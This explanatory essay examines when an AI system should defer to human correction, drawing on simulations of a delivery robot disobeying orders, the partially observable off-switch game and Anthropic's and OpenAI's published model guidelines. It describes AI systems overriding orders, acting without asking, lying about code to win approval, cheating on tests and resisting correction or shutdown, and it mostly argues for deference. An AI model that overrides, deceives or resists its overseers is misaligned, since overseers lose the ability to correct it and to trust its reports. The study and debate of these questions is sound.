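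Suppose a customer chooses routes for a delivery robot and wants the quickest, but misreads the map one time in ten. After 50 orders, the robot can tell that the customer wants speed, so when the customer next picks a slow road by mistake, it takes the fast one. A robot that always obeyed would keep taking the wrong road one time in ten. But the first robot can use its better judgement only by disobeying some orders.

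In simulations, a human chose among ten actions, each described by ten random features. The learning robot earned more than the obedient one. Over time it also obeyed less, until it followed only the orders that were best. When the human made more mistakes, the robot eventually gained more by disobeying, but this took longer because the orders were weaker evidence of what the human wanted.

These results assume that the robot can represent everything the human cares about. When Milli and colleagues left out some of the features, the robot obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Suppose the customer avoids a certain street because children cross it on their way to school, but the robot accounts only for speed. It will treat each order to avoid the street as a map-reading mistake and wrongly correct it, much as commentators thought AlphaGo's move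 37 was a mistake because they couldn't see the reason for it.

Giving the robot too many features is much safer than giving it too few. With irrelevant extra features, the simulated robot obeyed more than it needed to, but eventually gained as much as it could have.

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing a relevant feature. At first it obeys every order, and for each one it looks for preferences that would make that order the best choice. If its model includes all the relevant features, it will nearly always find some. But if the model includes only speed and the customer picks the second-fastest of three routes, neither a wish to go fast nor a wish to go slowly can explain the choice. If this happens often, the robot should stop guessing what the customer prefers and keep obeying. In simulations with ten trial orders, robots that made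 this check did better than the others when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

The check wouldn't catch every problem, because the model treats human mistakes as random. Some of the bail judges were consistently reluctant to release defendants who had no telephone number, although lacking one was a weak predictor of risk. A robot learning from those judges could conclude that they cared about telephone numbers for their own sake, and copy the mistake. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience.

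### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their main example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The AI has obtained code for the job, written for either the old version (legacy code) or the new one (modern code), and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

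| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. Suppose the AI always asks for permission but doesn't mention the type of code. For a human with version 1.0, running the code has an even chance of yielding +3 or −5, an average of −1, so the human should refuse. For a human with version 2.0, it has an even chance of yielding −1 or +5, an average of +2, so the human should agree. The average result over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

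The AI can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The improvement comes entirely from running legacy code on version 1.0, which the human would have refused. That refusal would have been a sensible decision by the human, but a wrong correction given everything the human and the AI knew between them.

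If the AI can tell the human which type of code it has, the human can approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones.

| Plan | Average result |
|---|---|
| AI runs any code without asking | 0.5 |
| AI always asks, without naming the type of code | 1 |
| AI runs legacy code and asks about modern code | 1.75 |
| AI names the type of code and the human decides | 2 |

In this example, a one-word explanation does better than either silent deference or disobedience. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always defer without losing anything. Likewise, if the human can tell the AI everything, the AI never needs to defer. In the example, the human could state the version number once and let the AI decide from then on, which would also earn 2. These results show that sharing information is valuable, but they are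 not a reason to prefer that the human have the final say.

Partial explanations can make an AI ask its overseer less often. Garber and colleagues prove that in some games, adding just one message to those the AI can send turns an AI that always asks into one that almost never does. The extra message allows new joint plans between the AI and the human, and the best of these may involve asking less.

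Telling the human more can also make the AI defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the human knows only the first digit, the best plan is for the AI to ask every time. If the human knows the full version number, the best plan is for the AI to run one type of code without asking, which earns an average payoff of 1.33, compared with 1.17 for asking every time. A company that measured safety by how often its AI asked for permission could therefore see that figure fall after training its staff better.

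The model also assumes that asking carries no penalty. If each question in the original example carries a penalty of *c*, naming the code and asking every time earns 2 − *c*, while asking only about modern code earns 1.75 − *c*/2. When the penalty is above 0.5, the AI does better by running legacy code without asking. The model further assumes that the human is rational, that both sides know the rules and that they make only one decision.

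The model's most important assumption is that the AI and the human have the same goal. If the AI wanted to do damage and the human trusted it, it could call legacy code modern and modern code legacy. The human would then approve exactly the two bad combinations, for an average of −1.5. If the AI simply ran code without asking, the average result would be no worse than 0, because the AI doesn't know which version the human has. Lying would do more harm than disobeying because the human would unknowingly supply that information. An explanation from an AI with unknown goals is therefore useful mainly when the human can check it, for instance by opening the file.

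### When the AI's goals may be wrong

Developers have to decide how a model should respond to correction without being certain that training has given it good goals. Some current models often cheat in tests, which is a good reason not to assume their goals are good.

| | Model accepts corrections | Model resists when it is sure |
|---|---|---|
| Its goals are good | Wrong corrections cost something | Nothing is lost |
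| Its goals are bad | People can stop it | It may do great harm |

Let *q* be the probability that the goals are bad, *C* the net cost of having a good model accept every correction, and *D* the harm that a bad model would do by resisting. Accepting corrections is the better policy when

*qD* > (1 − *q*)*C*.

If *q* is 1 percent, *D* has to be more than 99 times *C*. The model's confidence can't show which row of the table applies, because a model with bad goals may be just as sure that it is right. A well-meaning model may also be just as sure while missing part of what people care about, like the delivery robot that accounted only for speed.

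This argument is strongest when corrections are rare and a bad model could do enormous damage. It is weaker when the AI is far better informed than its overseers and they correct it all the time. Suppose a model manages a retailer's stock, and staff correct it 1,000 times a year. 900 of the corrections are wrong and lose $1,000 each, while 100 are right and save $1,000 each, so accepting them all costs a net $800,000 a year. With *q* at 1 percent, that cost is justified only if a bad model that resisted correction would do more than $79 million of harm a year. That much harm is hard to imagine if the model can only order car parts, but easy to imagine if it runs a power grid.

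But developers often sell the same model for both kinds of work, and a model that has learned to resist correction in a stockroom may also resist it elsewhere. The model itself would also have to judge whether it was sure enough to resist.

Deference can lead to many worse decisions in less extreme cases too. In the urgent-care visits that Zeltzer and colleagues studied, reviewers preferred the AI's recommendation in about 21 percent of cases and the doctor's in 11 percent. If those figures are right, always deferring to the doctor would produce a worse recommendation in about ten more visits per 100 than never deferring.

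People can avoid much of this harm without letting the AI disobey them. The retailer could stop its staff from changing orders for products where their corrections usually lose money. After the collision at Überlingen, aviation similarly gave the automated command priority over the controller's. In both cases the machine's decision stands because people gave it that authority, and they can withdraw the authority if the machine starts to fail. An AI that took the same authority for itself might make identical decisions at first, but nobody could be sure of stopping it later.

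That solution requires overseers to learn from their wrong corrections, but many never find out which corrections were wrong. It also has to be in place before an emergency. Accepting a correction is usually the cautious choice because people can change their minds afterwards, but a mistaken order to stop may do permanent harm if the AI is landing a plane.

An order to stop is also different from an order to do something harmful. An AI that accepts the first but refuses the second stays under human control without becoming a tool for anyone who can give it instructions. The distinction matters because the argument for deference assumes that the overseer's goals are better than those of a model gone wrong, which isn't true of every overseer.

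### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic draws much the same distinction for its model Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) relies mostly on cultivating good judgement, partly because fixed rules often fail to anticipate a situation. But Anthropic acknowledges that clear rules make violations easier to spot and a model harder to manipulate. It takes a firmer line on legitimate human oversight, which it asks Claude not to undermine even when Claude is confident that it is right. Anthropic accepts that this will sometimes lead to a worse result.

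Claude may express strong disagreement with a correction through legitimate channels, and it may refuse to take part in a project it finds morally abhorrent, even if Anthropic orders it to. It may not resist correction or shutdown by lying, sabotaging the work or trying to escape from Anthropic's control. Claude does not have to obey someone just because they have obtained its weights, the numbers that make up the model.

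Claude also has to be open about refusing. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, it should act as a "transparent conscientious objector". It must not deliberately do poor work while implying that it is doing its best. But it doesn't have to give its reasons. Withholding them may be wise if they would help someone misuse the model, though the file-deletion example shows what an honest overseer could lose as a result.

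OpenAI asks for something similar in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced the October 2026 version, states that models should use good judgement where their instructions run out, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Cornelißen (2026) in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, the new version's section on oversight states that a model should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown.

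Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, adds that the model should flag any disagreement with people's decisions and check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection, for example by pointing out that they may regret sending an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. The learning robot in the study by Milli and colleagues would break this rule when it replaces an order with its own estimate of what the human wants. Under the Model Spec, the delivery robot should say that another road is faster and then, if the customer insists, take the slow one.

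According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Claude's new constitution*, some people think OpenAI's approach is safer than Anthropic's because a model with long-term goals could more easily conclude that it has to subvert human control for the greater good. A model whose only goal is to follow its current instructions would have less reason to do so. But it would also have less reason to refuse a harmful instruction, so its safety would depend more on the people giving the instructions and on the rules that OpenAI places above them. The disagreement is partly about whether a model that wrongly overrules people is more dangerous than an obedient model that people misuse.

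Neither company can make a model defer just by writing that it should. Cornelißen quotes OpenAI's admission that the models people now use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz criticises many of the Model Spec's new examples because their answers are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One such case would be a model that knows far more than its overseer and receives a hundred wrong corrections a day.

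According to Mowshowitz, the new Model Spec also forbids a model from getting around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. Suppose an agent has to free up disk space, but it isn't allowed to delete the only large files left. Even if it correctly judges that nobody needs them, it can't have another agent delete them, so the task fails. But a person who learns why can delete the files or change the rule.
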